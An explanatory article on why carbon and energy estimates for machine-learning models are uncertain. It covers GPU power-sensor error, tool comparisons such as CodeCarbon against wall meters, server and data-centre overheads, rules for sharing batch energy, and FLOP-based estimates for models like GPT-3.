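# Why precise carbon estimates for machine-learning models are hard: uncertainty in hardware, grid data and system boundaries

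## How a carbon estimate is calculated and where it can go wrong

A carbon estimate for a machine-learning model is a figure for the greenhouse gases that building or running the model adds to the atmosphere. Researchers publish these estimates with new models, and companies include them in environmental reports. The model's emissions aren't measured directly, because they come from power stations and chip factories that also serve many other customers. Estimators instead calculate the model's share by multiplying several quantities, each of which has its own sources of error.

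A model causes emissions during training and inference. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output (a large language model has billions). Software runs through a body of data and adjusts the parameters a little at each step, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Inference means running the trained model, for example to answer a question sent to a chatbot. Emissions from both are calculated the same way, since in both cases chips draw electricity for some length of time. Most of these chips are accelerators, which are specialised for machine-learning arithmetic, such as GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs.

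### The formula

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the total used over a period, or power multiplied by time, and is usually measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh). A 1,000-watt heater uses one kWh in an hour, and a 100-watt bulb takes ten hours to use the same amount. Emissions depend on energy, so estimating them requires knowing how long a chip ran as well as its wattage.

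Fossil-fuel power stations release mostly carbon dioxide (CO2), but supplying electricity also releases other greenhouse gases such as methane. Estimators convert these gases into carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), a unit that measures each gas by its warming effect relative to CO2. *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (2025) divides a computing device's emissions into two types. Operational emissions come from producing the electricity the device uses, and embodied emissions come from making, transporting, installing and disposing of it.

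The whole calculation fits in three lines:

```
operational emissions = accelerator energy × server allowance × PUE × carbon intensity
total emissions       = operational emissions + share of embodied emissions
emissions per use     = total emissions ÷ number of uses
```

Accelerator energy is the chip's average power multiplied by its running time. The server allowance is a multiplier that accounts for the processors, memory, fans and network equipment around the accelerator. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers, so it includes cooling and electrical losses. Carbon intensity is the CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. In *MLCA*, Morand, Ligozat and Névéol calculate the embodied share by multiplying the emissions from producing the hardware by the fraction of its lifetime working hours that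 the job took.

Take a tiny job: one accelerator that draws 400 watts on average for ten hours. Suitable values for the other quantities come from Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, who estimated the emissions of developing the Olmo 3 language models. For their GPU cluster in Texas they used a server allowance of 1.74, a PUE of 1.2, a carbon intensity of 0.332 kg per kWh and embodied emissions of 0.013 kg per GPU-hour. With slightly rounder numbers the job works out like this:

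| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator energy | 0.4 kW × 10 h | 4 kWh |
| With the rest of the server | × 1.75 | 7 kWh |
| With the rest of the building | × 1.2 | 8.4 kWh |
| Operational emissions | × 0.33 kg CO2e per kWh | 2.8 kg CO2e |
| With embodied emissions | + 10 h × 0.013 kg | 2.9 kg CO2e |
| Per use, if the job answered 1,000 requests | ÷ 1,000 | 2.9 g CO2e |

The last step is simple for an inference job if the requests have been counted, but a training job has no requests to count yet. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) spreads the training emissions over all the requests the model will answer in its lifetime, then adds the emissions from answering each one.

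The operational part is a product, so a percentage error in any factor causes the same percentage error in the result. If the right server allowance were 1.5 instead of 1.75, operational emissions would fall by a seventh. The embodied part is added separately, and in this example doubling it would raise the total by less than 5%.

### Five sources of uncertainty

The multiplication is simple, but the numbers are uncertain, and so is the choice of which numbers to include. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, lists eight causes of uncertainty in its 2006 guidelines for national emissions inventories. For a machine-learning model, five sources are enough to describe the uncertainty.

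*Measurement error* is the difference between an instrument's reading and the true value. A kitchen scale that shows 205 grams for a 200-gram bag of flour has an error of 5 grams. In the formula, the obvious source of measurement error is the accelerator's power sensor, which may read high or low. The IPCC distinguishes random errors, which scatter around the true value, from systematic errors, which lean in one direction. Averaging ten weighings of the flour removes most of the scatter, but if the scale always reads five grams heavy, the average will still be about five grams too high.

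*Missing information* is a fact that somebody knows or could record but has not published. For a model, this may be the location of the data centre, the number of chip-hours or the PUE. Information on embodied emissions is almost entirely missing because, as Morrison and colleagues point out, GPU manufacturers do not disclose the impact of making their products. An estimator then has to use a substitute, which may be inaccurate. A common one is the chip's rated power in place of its actual power. According to Dainelli, Mozaffari and colleagues (2026), in *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications*, rated power can overstate the energy when the chip is not fully busy, and can understate it because the rating covers only the accelerator.

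*Variability* means real differences that a single figure leaves out. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of body weight, which differs across a population however accurate the scale. Carbon intensity also varies, because the mix of power stations on a grid shifts from hour to hour. *A Beginner's Guide to Power and Energy Measurement and Estimation* (Jagannadharao, Beckage and colleagues, 2024) reports that two chips of the same model can draw different power when idle. It also reports a surprising spread in the energy used by a single training epoch (one pass through the training data), and attributes much of it to some batches of examples being more complex than others.

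*Choice of method* is a decision about what to count or how to assign it. Two estate agents with identical tape measures will give different floor areas for the same flat if only one of them includes the balcony. An estimator has to decide whether embodied emissions belong in the total, for instance, or whether the job should answer for electricity that the server would have used while idle. Even CO2e contains a choice. Methane warms strongly but leaves the air much sooner than CO2, so it weighs more in a sum over 20 years than in a sum over 100. Pizzol, Watanabe and colleagues (2024), in *Guide on the appraisal of uncertainty in the LCA of bio-based products*, give the choice between those two periods as an example of uncertainty in the model as opposed to the data. (LCA is life cycle assessment, the study of a product's environmental effects from raw material to waste.)

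*Unknown future use* is uncertainty about things that have not happened yet, such as how many requests a model will answer before its developer retires it, or how long a chip will stay in service. Morrison and colleagues spread the emissions from manufacturing a GPU over four years, or about 35,000 hours of continuous use. Morand and colleagues assume six years at 85% use, or about 44,700 hours. The longer life gives the same chip about a fifth less embodied carbon per hour, and neither assumption can be shown to be wrong when the chip is bought.

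A single input can be uncertain for several reasons at once. If the developer has not said where a job ran, for example, estimators have to guess the carbon intensity of the electricity. Carbon intensity also varies by the hour in any location, and estimators disagree about whether to use the average for all electricity on the grid or the extra emissions from one more unit of demand.

### Who can reduce what

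Whoever runs the hardware can reduce measurement error by calibrating the sensor or installing a better meter, but outsiders can't. Missing information becomes available when its holder publishes it, and for a language model the holder is usually the developer, the data-centre operator or the chip manufacturer. A few facts can greatly reduce uncertainty. *Carbon Footprinting of Electronics*, from the Olivetti Group at MIT, reports that the uncertainty in the footprint of an average 2013 microprocessor was 100%, and that fully specifying just 3 of 150 production parameters would have cut it to 10%.

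More data can give a more precise average without making the individual values vary less. Paciornik, Gillenwater and colleagues (2019) explain in *Uncertainties*, a chapter of the IPCC's updated guidelines, that the standard error, which describes how precisely a sample estimates the average, falls as the sample grows, while the standard deviation, which describes how far individual values lie from the average, stays about the same. A year of hourly readings therefore gives a very close estimate of a grid's average carbon intensity, but the intensity still varies just as much from hour to hour. The average is good enough for a server that ran steadily all year, but it may be a poor guide to a job that ran for ten hours on a windy night.

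If the operator kept a log of which ten hours the job ran, however, the estimator can look up the grid data for those hours, and most of the doubt about the grid goes away. This is consistent with the EPA's rule that nobody can reduce variability, only characterise it better. The hours on the grid still differ from one another, and the log only removes the estimator's ignorance of which ones apply. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an engineering uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. On that view, whether an uncertainty is irreducible depends on who is making the estimate and what records they have. Someone planning next month's job faces variability in the grid that someone with the log of last month's job mostly does not.

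Uncertainty about a model's future use is temporarily irreducible for a different reason, which is that no one can measure today how many requests the model will answer next year. The IPCC (2005), in guidance for its own authors, recommends handling unpredictable human behaviour with scenarios that span a plausible range and state their assumptions. After retiring the model, the developer can count the requests in its server logs. If it keeps the logs private, outsiders remain uncertain because they lack that information.

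Neither waiting nor collecting more data can settle a choice of method. An estimator can state the choice, defend it and show the result of choosing otherwise, and colleagues can agree on a convention. So people may call the variation between hours on a grid, next year's request count and a dispute over idle electricity all "irreducible" and mean something different each time. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) makes a similar complaint about research on the predictions of machine-learning models, where a scheme with two categories is used for many more concepts, and quantities that ought to be separate get mixed up.

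### Why a better meter cannot decide what to count

Even with a perfect meter, estimators can disagree about how much energy to assign to a job. Suppose the accelerator in the ten-hour job draws 400 watts while the job runs and 100 watts when it is switched on but idle. One estimator assigns the job everything the chip used, 4 kWh. Another assigns it only the extra 300 watts, or 3 kWh, because the chip would have been on anyway. With every other factor in the table unchanged, the first arrives at 2.9 kg and the second at 2.2 kg. Jagannadharao and colleagues advise publishing both kinds of figure where possible.

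JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, defines definitional uncertainty as the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in a quantity's definition. It is the smallest uncertainty that any measurement of that quantity can achieve in practice. For example, people are slightly taller in the morning than in the evening, so "height" without a time of day is uncertain by perhaps a centimetre, even when measured with a laser accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre. Adding "barefoot, at eight in the morning" to the definition removes most of that uncertainty.

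Defining "the energy of the job" more exactly also helps, but only partly. The two estimators can each define it exactly enough to measure with a meter, but they will then have two different quantities and can't use the meter readings to choose between them.

The purpose of the estimate can help decide which figure to use. Morand and colleagues describe two types of life cycle assessment, using a bus network as an example. An attributional assessment covers the impacts of carrying 10,000 people a day over 15 km, while a consequential one covers the impacts of adding 1,000 passengers a day to the buses that already run. If a company wants to divide a data centre's yearly emissions among its users, counting only the extra 300 watts leaves the idle electricity unassigned, so the full 4 kWh is the better figure. If a researcher is deciding whether to start one more job on a machine that will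 stay on regardless, 3 kWh is closer to the electricity that the decision would add.

*Quantitative Inventory Uncertainty*, GHG Protocol guidance for companies on estimating their products' emissions, includes a worked example that separates uncertainty in the data from the choice of electricity mix. The example estimates a printer toner cartridge's emissions at 155 kg of CO2e per 50,000 pages. Uncertain data, such as old figures for the printer's electricity use, give a range of 141 to 170 kg. The example then replaces the national electricity mix with a more local one and with a continental one, and reports each result separately. Better data on the printer would narrow the range, but someone would still have to choose the mix.

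## Measuring the electricity, from the chip sensor to the building meter

The accelerator energy in the formula usually comes from a sensor on the accelerator. Other meters sit further out: inside the server, at its plug, or where the building connects to the grid. A meter further out captures more of the electricity a job uses, but also more of the electricity used for other people's work. An estimator therefore has to add the electricity a close meter misses, or work out the job's share of a distant meter's reading.

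### The sensor on the chip

Most of the current that feeds a modern GPU passes through small resistors of known resistance. A monitoring circuit can measure the voltage across a resistor, calculate the current from it and multiply by the supply voltage to get the power in watts. Programs read the result through NVML, NVIDIA's library for monitoring GPUs, or through nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that comes with the driver and uses NVML.

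For years NVIDIA's documentation gave the accuracy of these power readings as plus or minus 5 watts. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, studied the power sensor on over 70 GPUs of more than 25 models. On about 20 cards they had physical access to, they put an external meter between the power supply and the GPU and logged its readings 5,000 times a second. A test program held each card at steady loads from idle to full to compare the sensor with the meter at each level.

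On a given card, the sensor's readings rose in an almost perfectly straight line with the meter's, but the slope was slightly wrong. The error was usually within 5% of the power, in either direction, so the reading for an H100, a data-centre GPU that can draw 700 watts, could be off by 35 watts, far more than 5. A resistor would be expected to cause a percentage error, since manufacturers guarantee its resistance only to within some percentage. According to Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, NVIDIA's documentation now suggests 5% too.

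The size of the error differs from card to card, even between cards of the same model, and Yang and colleagues found no pattern by model or manufacturer. The sensor is therefore good for comparing two programs on one card, where both readings are off by the same proportion, but less good for comparing two cards. The external meter also had an error, because it missed a minor supply line that can carry up to 10 watts.

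### How often the sensor looks

A sensor can be accurate at each reading and still give the wrong energy total if it reads at the wrong moments. Yang and colleagues found that the A100, the data-centre GPU before the H100, updates its power figure every 100 milliseconds but averages only 25 milliseconds of activity to produce it, so the readings exclude 75% of the runtime. The H100 does the same when a user requests "instant" power, but its default reading is an average over the past second.

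Suppose a program on an A100 repeats a cycle of exactly 100 milliseconds, drawing 400 watts for the first half and 100 watts for the second. The true average is 250 watts, but the sensor measures the same quarter of every cycle, so it may report a constant 400 watts or a constant 100. If the cycle takes 110 milliseconds instead, each reading falls at a different point in it, and after 11 readings (1.1 seconds) the sensor has measured every part. The average of those readings is close to 250 watts.

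Long jobs mostly resemble the second case, because real training steps vary a little in length and drift in and out of phase with the sensor. Short jobs end before this drift can even out the errors. When Yang and colleagues ran nine ordinary programs once each and used the uncorrected readings, their energy estimates were off by 39% on average. They then repeated each program for at least 32 iterations or 5 seconds, inserted small delays to shift its phase, and discarded readings taken while power was still climbing. This cut the average error to about 5%.

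The remaining 5% was almost entirely the resistor error, which a longer run does not reduce. If the card in the ten-hour job reads 5% low, it records 3.8 kWh instead of 4 kWh, and it will also read 5% low over a thousand-hour job. Calibrating the card once against an external meter can remove the error. Using many cards also helps if their errors are independent and centred on zero, and 1,000 such cards would have a combined error of about 0.16%. Yang and colleagues warn that this cancellation is not guaranteed, and it would fail if a manufacturer's resistors all erred in the same direction.

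Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, trained 500 small image-recognition networks on an H100 server GPU and compared nvidia-smi with a calibrated laboratory meter. The correlation between the two was only 0.64 for single epochs, which lasted about 12 seconds, but 0.99 for complete training runs. In 39% of the epochs, nvidia-smi returned ten readings or fewer when it should have returned over a hundred.

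Despite a correlation of 0.99, nvidia-smi typically read about 8 watt-hours (Wh) too low, and the median run used 67 Wh. Some of that gap may come from the comparison itself. The laboratory meter measured the entire server, so Kocher and colleagues had to subtract an estimate of the electricity used by everything except the GPU, and they describe the constant they subtracted as a lower bound.

### Drivers and energy counters

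The power figure from nvidia-smi also depends on the driver version. On most GPUs released since 2020, apart from the A100, older drivers gave a one-second average. Driver 530, released in spring 2023, shortened the window to 100 milliseconds, but later drivers went back to one second and offered the shorter window as a separate option. On NVIDIA's GH200, which packages a GPU with a conventional processor, Yang and colleagues found that the "instant" GPU figure includes the processor's power. Van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues (2025) point out in *PowerSensor3* that even instant readings refresh only about ten times a second. They built an external sensor that takes 20,000 readings a second, from less than €100 of components.

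Many newer data-centre GPUs also have a counter that keeps a running total of the energy they have used. A program reads the counter before and after a job and subtracts. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) relies on this counter because one-second power averages blur events that last less than a second. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that the counter is missing from the workstation and consumer cards that most academic groups own. On one newer server card, nvidia-smi showed no counter, and the researchers found it only by querying NVML directly.

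An energy counter avoids the error that comes from reading power too infrequently. It presumably still has the resistor error, since the power data has to come from the same current sensor. Comparing the counter with an external meter would show whether it also captures the 75 milliseconds that an A100's power reading leaves out.

Chips of the same model differ from one another, and better sensors wouldn't change that. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) covers more than 90% of the GPUs in five large computing centres. Speed varied by 8% on average between GPUs of the same model in the same centre, and by up to 22%, with a few outliers 1.5 times slower than the median. *ClusterBench* (2026) attributes such differences to manufacturing, which leaves each chip with a slightly different leakage current and achievable clock speed. If two chips run at the same power limit and one takes 8%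 longer, it uses about 8% more energy for the same work. This is variability in the sense of the previous section, so even an exact measurement of one chip may not describe another.

### Rated power against profiling software

Researchers who don't want to handle sensors themselves use tools, and the two best known work quite differently. The ML Emissions Calculator is a web form. It multiplies the hardware's rated power by the running time and then by a carbon intensity. CodeCarbon is a software library that runs alongside a program and, by default, samples power every 15 seconds. CodeCarbon's *Methodology* sets out which parts of its figure come from measurement:

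- For an NVIDIA GPU, CodeCarbon reads NVML. If it can't reach a supported GPU library, it leaves the GPU out of the total altogether.
- For the main processor (CPU), it reads the hardware's energy counters if it has permission. Otherwise it estimates power from the processor's rated power and how busy it is.
- For memory, it nearly always guesses, from the likely number of memory modules.
- For cooling and other building overhead, it multiplies by a PUE of 1.0, meaning no overhead, unless the user enters another value.

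The fallbacks can produce very different estimates. At 50% load, the processor estimate is 21% of rated power if the user tracks the whole machine, but if the user tracks only a program that fills half the cores, the estimate is 50% of rated power. Users who don't read the startup log may not know which method produced their figure. To guard against this, *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* uses software that stores the source of every energy reading next to the reading and never accepts a zero as a measurement.

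Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, checked both tools against electricity use measured at the wall socket. He plugged a workstation with one RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU, into a cheap household energy meter and pointed a camera at the display so that software could read the digits. He ran each of 50 trained models three times, with runs of two minutes for the 30 image classifiers and 15 minutes for the 20 language models.

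The rated-power method's errors ranged from −40% to +40%. It assumed a constant 300 watts, which was too high for small models that barely used the GPU and too low for large ones. The most demanding model drew 534 watts at the wall. The errors depend partly on the 300-watt figure, which Fischer took from the calculator's own list. NVIDIA rates the RTX 4090 at 450 watts, and with that figure the method would have overestimated electricity use for more models and underestimated it for fewer.

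CodeCarbon tracked the differences between models much better, but its estimates were always 20–30% too low. The missing energy went to parts with no sensor that software can read, such as the power supply, fans and motherboard. Because the error was always in the same direction, it is easy to correct for that workstation by multiplying by about 1.33, which would bring most results close to the meter reading.

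Estimates based on rated power can be further off than in Fischer's test. *LLMCarbon* (2023) compared the calculator's estimates with published figures for training large models and found gaps of more than 69%, because the calculator assumes that every device runs at peak speed and peak power throughout. The H100 in Kocher and colleagues' test is rated at 700 watts but drew between 146 and 305 watts while training.

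The rated-power method can also give the right total by luck. If the chip in the ten-hour job was an H100, the method gives 7 kWh, although the chip used 4 kWh. The whole server used 7 kWh in the worked example, so the overestimate for the chip happened to equal the energy used by the rest of the server, which the method left out.

### What changes in a server

The error Fischer found should have the same direction in a data centre, because servers also have fans and power supplies that the chip sensors don't cover. Its size should differ, because it depends on how many watts go unmeasured and how many the chips draw, and a desktop with one GPU is a poor guide to either. Fischer lists the single test machine as a limitation.

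Kocher and colleagues ran CodeCarbon on a server with four H100s, two processors and 2,000 gigabytes of memory. Its estimate was within 10.3% of their laboratory meter, much closer than on the desktop, but only because two large errors mostly cancelled out. The version they used assumed 3 watts for every 8 gigabytes of memory, or 750 watts, when the memory drew about 12. It also missed the power drawn by parts that neither the GPU nor the processor sensors cover, which ranged from 783 watts with the server idle to 941 watts under a stress test.

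CodeCarbon has since replaced the memory rule with one that assigns at most 5 watts to each module, or roughly 70 watts for 2,000 gigabytes. This is closer to the memory's actual power draw, but it would lower the estimated total for the same server by about 680 watts, moving it further from the meter reading.

Gay, Bilinski and Ligozat (2024), in *Coca4ai*, put a wattmeter on every server of a small research cluster with 32 GPUs. For jobs that finished normally over 20 days, the software recorded 76 kWh and the wattmeters 229 kWh, 3.0 times as much. For jobs that the scheduler stopped for running too long, the ratio was 4.7. Multiplying the software's readings by a constant brought them within 16% of the wattmeters on average, but the constant is a compromise between these different ratios.

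Newer hardware still has the problem. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured a server with two GPUs of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, using the power sensors built into the server. While a language model worked through programming tasks, the server drew 1,406 watts on average:

| Component | Power | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs | 785 W | 55.9% |
| Two processors | 333 W | 23.7% |
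| Memory | 14 W | 1.0% |
| Fans, power conversion and everything else | 274 W | 19.5% |

Across three kinds of work, GPU readings alone missed 41–45% of the server's energy. The server allowance for the programming tasks is 1,406 ÷ 785, or about 1.8, close to the 1.74 that Morrison and colleagues used for their cluster in Texas. Luo and colleagues had no external meter, so their figure depends on the server's own sensors, and the split within the last row is partly estimated.

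Put side by side, the comparisons give very different corrections:

| Study | Hardware | What the software left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer | Desktop with one GPU | 20–30% |
| Kocher and colleagues | Server with four GPUs | 10.3%, after errors that cancelled |
| Luo and colleagues | Server with two GPUs | 41–45%, reading GPUs only |
| Gay and colleagues | Cluster with 32 GPUs | 67%, for completed jobs |

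Much of the spread comes from how busy the machines were. Kocher and colleagues used only one of the four GPUs in most of their tests. At its peak, that GPU drew 305 watts, while fans, power conversion and other unmeasured parts drew roughly 811 watts, so the allowance would be over 3.6 before even counting the processors. Applying that figure to a server with all its GPUs at work would badly overstate the energy. When the load is steady, the overhead is close to a fixed number of watts. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, found this on two machines, where external readings rose linearly with the GPU sensor's readings, plus a constant. An estimator who knows the server model can do better by adding those watts to the GPU reading than by multiplying it.

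### From the server to the building

The next factor in the formula, PUE, accounts for the electricity the building uses beyond the computers themselves. An operator can calculate it from meters at the grid connection and at the computers, so it is among the easier quantities to measure. It also varies a lot between buildings. Google reports an average of 1.09 for its data centres, while Kocher and colleagues cite an industry average of 1.58 for 2020. Using the industry average for a job that ran at Google's average would overstate its energy use by 45%.

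PUE depends on which equipment counts as part of the server and which as part of the building. In the server that Luo and colleagues measured, the fans used about 133 watts, which count as computer power. Suppose that server and its share of the building's overhead draw about 1,533 watts, at a PUE of 1.09. If the operator replaced the fans with building equipment that used the same 133 watts, the total draw would stay the same, but the PUE would rise to 1.20 because less of the total would count as computer power. So an estimator who takes the server allowance from one site and the PUE from another can count the cooling twice, or not at all.

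The most complete published measurement of a running service comes from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, calculated the energy of a typical text prompt to the Gemini assistant in May 2025. They listed every model that the service used, including small ones that sort and rank, and identified the machines that ran each model. They read power at the machines' power supplies, so the figure didn't depend on chip sensors. They then multiplied by the time each machine was assigned to the model and by the PUE, and divided by the number of prompts. The result was 0.24 Wh:

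| Part | Energy per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Their processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines kept in reserve | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and other building overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

Elsworth and colleagues also calculated the energy per prompt with a method closer to earlier benchmarks and got 0.10 Wh, compared with 0.24 Wh for their fuller method. Leaving out equipment explains only part of this 2.4-fold gap. The narrower method counts only the accelerators, but it also uses data only from the 10% of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, to imitate a benchmark on well-filled machines. Going from those data centres to the whole fleet raises the accelerators' energy from 0.10 to 0.14 Wh, and adding the rest of the equipment raises the total to 0.24 Wh.

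The word "median" also needs care. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models, and reported the average of the model that served the prompt in the middle of the ranking. They chose this because a small share of very expensive prompts would pull up a plain average. The figure is a fair picture of an ordinary prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts wouldn't give Google's total, which includes the expensive ones. Google also hasn't published the number or typical length of the prompts, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. (The accompanying carbon figure, 0.03 g of CO2e, uses Google's clean-energy purchases.)

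Elsworth and colleagues left out the public internet and users' own devices, which Google doesn't control, and judged the network inside the data centre negligible for a text prompt. That is plausible for a short exchange that one machine can handle, but in training, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, and the network is harder to ignore. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) cites estimates that GPUs account for about 60% of the power in a multi-GPU server but only about 41% in a whole AI cluster. Storage matters less. At the 11.3 watts per terabyte that *LLMCarbon* gives for cloud storage, storing 100 terabytes of training data would draw about 1.1 kilowatts, compared with 400 kilowatts for a thousand GPUs at 400 watts each.

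*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) divides the measured power of the cluster that trained BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, into three parts. Dynamic power, which the training program itself added, was 54.5% of the total. Idle power, which the machines draw when they are on but doing nothing, was 32%, and the infrastructure around the machines used the remaining 13.5%. Counting only dynamic power would leave out almost half the electricity.

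### Power for machines that are waiting

Idle power varies widely as a share of the power drawn under load. Vercellino and colleagues measured H100s at 72.5 watts idle and 696 watts under a stress test, so an idle chip drew about a tenth of its maximum power. By contrast, *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023) reports wattmeter readings from a server that used 73% and 84% as much energy when idle as it did in two training experiments of the same length. A server's fans, processors and other GPUs keep drawing power when idle, and a small training job adds little to that.

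An idle GPU draws more power when it holds a model in memory. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) estimates that a server with four H100s would waste about 215 watts this way if the extra power adds up across GPUs, at about 54 watts each. Services keep models loaded anyway so that users don't have to wait for them to load.

*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* examines GPUs in this state, with a program loaded but no computing to do. In the academic training jobs studied, it accounted for 6% of the energy. In replays of traffic from commercial services, where requests come in bursts, the share was up to 65%. Google's 10% for idle machines is towards the low end of that range, which Elsworth and colleagues attribute to software that moves models between machines as demand changes. A smaller service with uneven traffic could easily have a higher share, so adding Google's 10% to another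 company's figures risks underestimating its energy use.

### Dividing the shared electricity

A building meter measures only the building's total electricity use, so somebody has to divide that total among the users. As with the ten-hour job, counting only the extra electricity each user's work drew would leave the idle and shared electricity unassigned.

Google counts the energy used by Gemini's reserve machines as Gemini's and divides it among the prompts. This is reasonable, since Google keeps those machines for Gemini users. The right allocation is less clear on a research cluster, where the same idle machines are available to hundreds of projects. The BLOOM team's early estimate, in *BLOOM* (2022), attributed 1.8 times as much carbon to idle equipment as to the energy of training. In a later breakdown of the same training run on the same computer, Luccioni and colleagues found that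 idle power was only about 0.6 times the dynamic power.

Sharing also happens inside a single chip. A server that runs a language model usually works on many requests at once, called a batch, because the chip handles a batch far more efficiently than the same requests in turn. Imagine that request A would use 10 joules alone and request B 14 joules, but that the two together use 16. (A joule is one watt for one second.) A meter gives the 16. There are several ways to split it:

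| Rule | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 8 J | 8 J | 16 J |
| In proportion to the energy each would use alone | 6.7 J | 9.3 J | 16 J |
| Shapley value | 6 J | 10 J | 16 J |
| Only the extra energy each adds to the other | 2 J | 6 J | 8 J |

*JouleShare* (2026) uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing shared gains. It averages the energy each request adds over every order in which the requests could have joined the batch. In a batch of two, if request A adds 10 joules when it joins first and 2 when it joins second, its share is 6 joules. If request B adds 14 joules when it joins first and 6 when it joins second, its share is 10.

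```
share of A = ½ × (energy of A alone) + ½ × (energy of A and B − energy of B alone)
           = ½ × 10 + ½ × (16 − 14) = 6 joules
```

The formula needs the energy that requests A and B would each use alone, but the chip ran them together. *JouleShare* reruns the requests in different combinations and measures each one. This is easy for two requests, but a batch of 20 has about a million possible combinations, so a company serving live traffic would have to estimate.

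Even a company that measured all million combinations would have to choose a rule for dividing the total. There are good arguments for the Shapley value, since its shares add up to the total and a request's share doesn't depend on its place in the queue. Equal shares also add up to the total, and a customer can check them without experiments.

The choice can make a large difference. When Luo and colleagues sent their server one request per second, it drew 1,185 watts and produced 401 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word). At 16 requests per second, it drew 1,375 watts and produced 1,494 tokens a second. Dividing total power by total tokens at this higher rate gives 0.92 joules per token. But the extra 1,093 tokens a second needed only 190 more watts, or 0.17 joules each. Here too, the right figure depends on the purpose, with 0.92 suited to dividing a bill among customers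 and 0.17 to deciding whether to add one more request.

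## Estimating the electricity when nobody has published a measurement

Only the operator of a data centre can read its meters, and most developers publish no electricity figures for their models. An outsider has to work from whatever is public, such as the model's size or the type of chip. Estimates usually start from the amount of arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. The estimator works out how many FLOPs the job needed, then how much electricity the chips used to perform them.

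### From arithmetic to electricity

A language model reads its training text in tokens. For each token, the chips multiply roughly every parameter by some number and add the result to a running total, which makes two FLOPs per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, so training needs about six FLOPs per parameter per token:

```
training FLOPs = 6 × parameters × training tokens
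chip-hours     = training FLOPs ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)
electricity    = chip-hours × power per chip, with its share of the server × PUE
```

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the most FLOPs a chip can perform in a second, and utilisation is the share of that speed the job achieved. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a good test of the method because OpenAI shared some measurements. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, used them to calculate its training electricity:

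| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion |
| Training tokens | about 300 billion |
| Training FLOPs | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| Peak speed of the V100 GPU | 125 trillion FLOPs per second |
| Utilisation | 20% |
| Chip-hours | 3.5 million |
| Power per chip, with its share of the server | 330 W |
| PUE | 1.10 |
| Electricity | 1,287 MWh |

An outsider would have known GPT-3's parameters and perhaps the tokens, but would have had to guess the utilisation, power and PUE. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) gives standard values for these. For a V100 it assumes 25% utilisation, a PUE of 1.2 and overheads that bring the power to about 404 watts per chip in a server with eight GPUs. For GPT-3 these values give about 1,350 MWh, which is 5% too high. The individual errors were larger but mostly cancelled out. The utilisation alone would have made the estimate 21% too low, while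 the power and the PUE would have made it 22% and 9% too high.

### Guessing the inputs

Developers of open models, which anyone can download, nearly always publish the number of parameters but often not the number of tokens. When the token count is missing, Wang and colleagues multiply the size of the dataset by the number of passes through it, or calculate the total from the number of training steps and the amount of text each chip handled per step. The multiplier of six is also approximate, and they put it between five and eight for most language models, depending on the design.

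Utilisation is harder to guess, because it depends on the chip, the model and the skill of the engineers. In the training runs that Patterson and colleagues examined, V100s reached about 20% of peak speed and Google's TPU v3 chips between 28% and 39%. The V100 is rated at 1.5 times as many FLOPs per watt as the TPU v3, but in the measured runs the TPU v3 performed twice as many as the V100.

A chip running far below its peak speed can use much more energy per operation, because its power draw falls less than its speed does. The general formula in *Hugging Carbon* instead assumes that a chip at half speed takes twice as long but draws half the power, so utilisation cancels out. Enskat and Wiesner measured power and utilisation while training models on six types of GPU, with batches of 1 to 128 examples. With 128 examples, the chips reached 28–44% of peak speed. With one example, they fell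 below 1.3% but still drew about 60% as much power as with 128, so each FLOP took more than ten times as much energy. In their more detailed calculation, Wang and colleagues use a fixed power for each type of chip, which fits these measurements better.

When no measurement is available, estimates commonly use the chip's rated power instead. The TPU v3 was rated at 450 watts, but Patterson and colleagues measured 245 to 310 watts, even including the chip's share of the server. The V100 was rated at 300 watts, and the figure including its share of the server was 330 watts.

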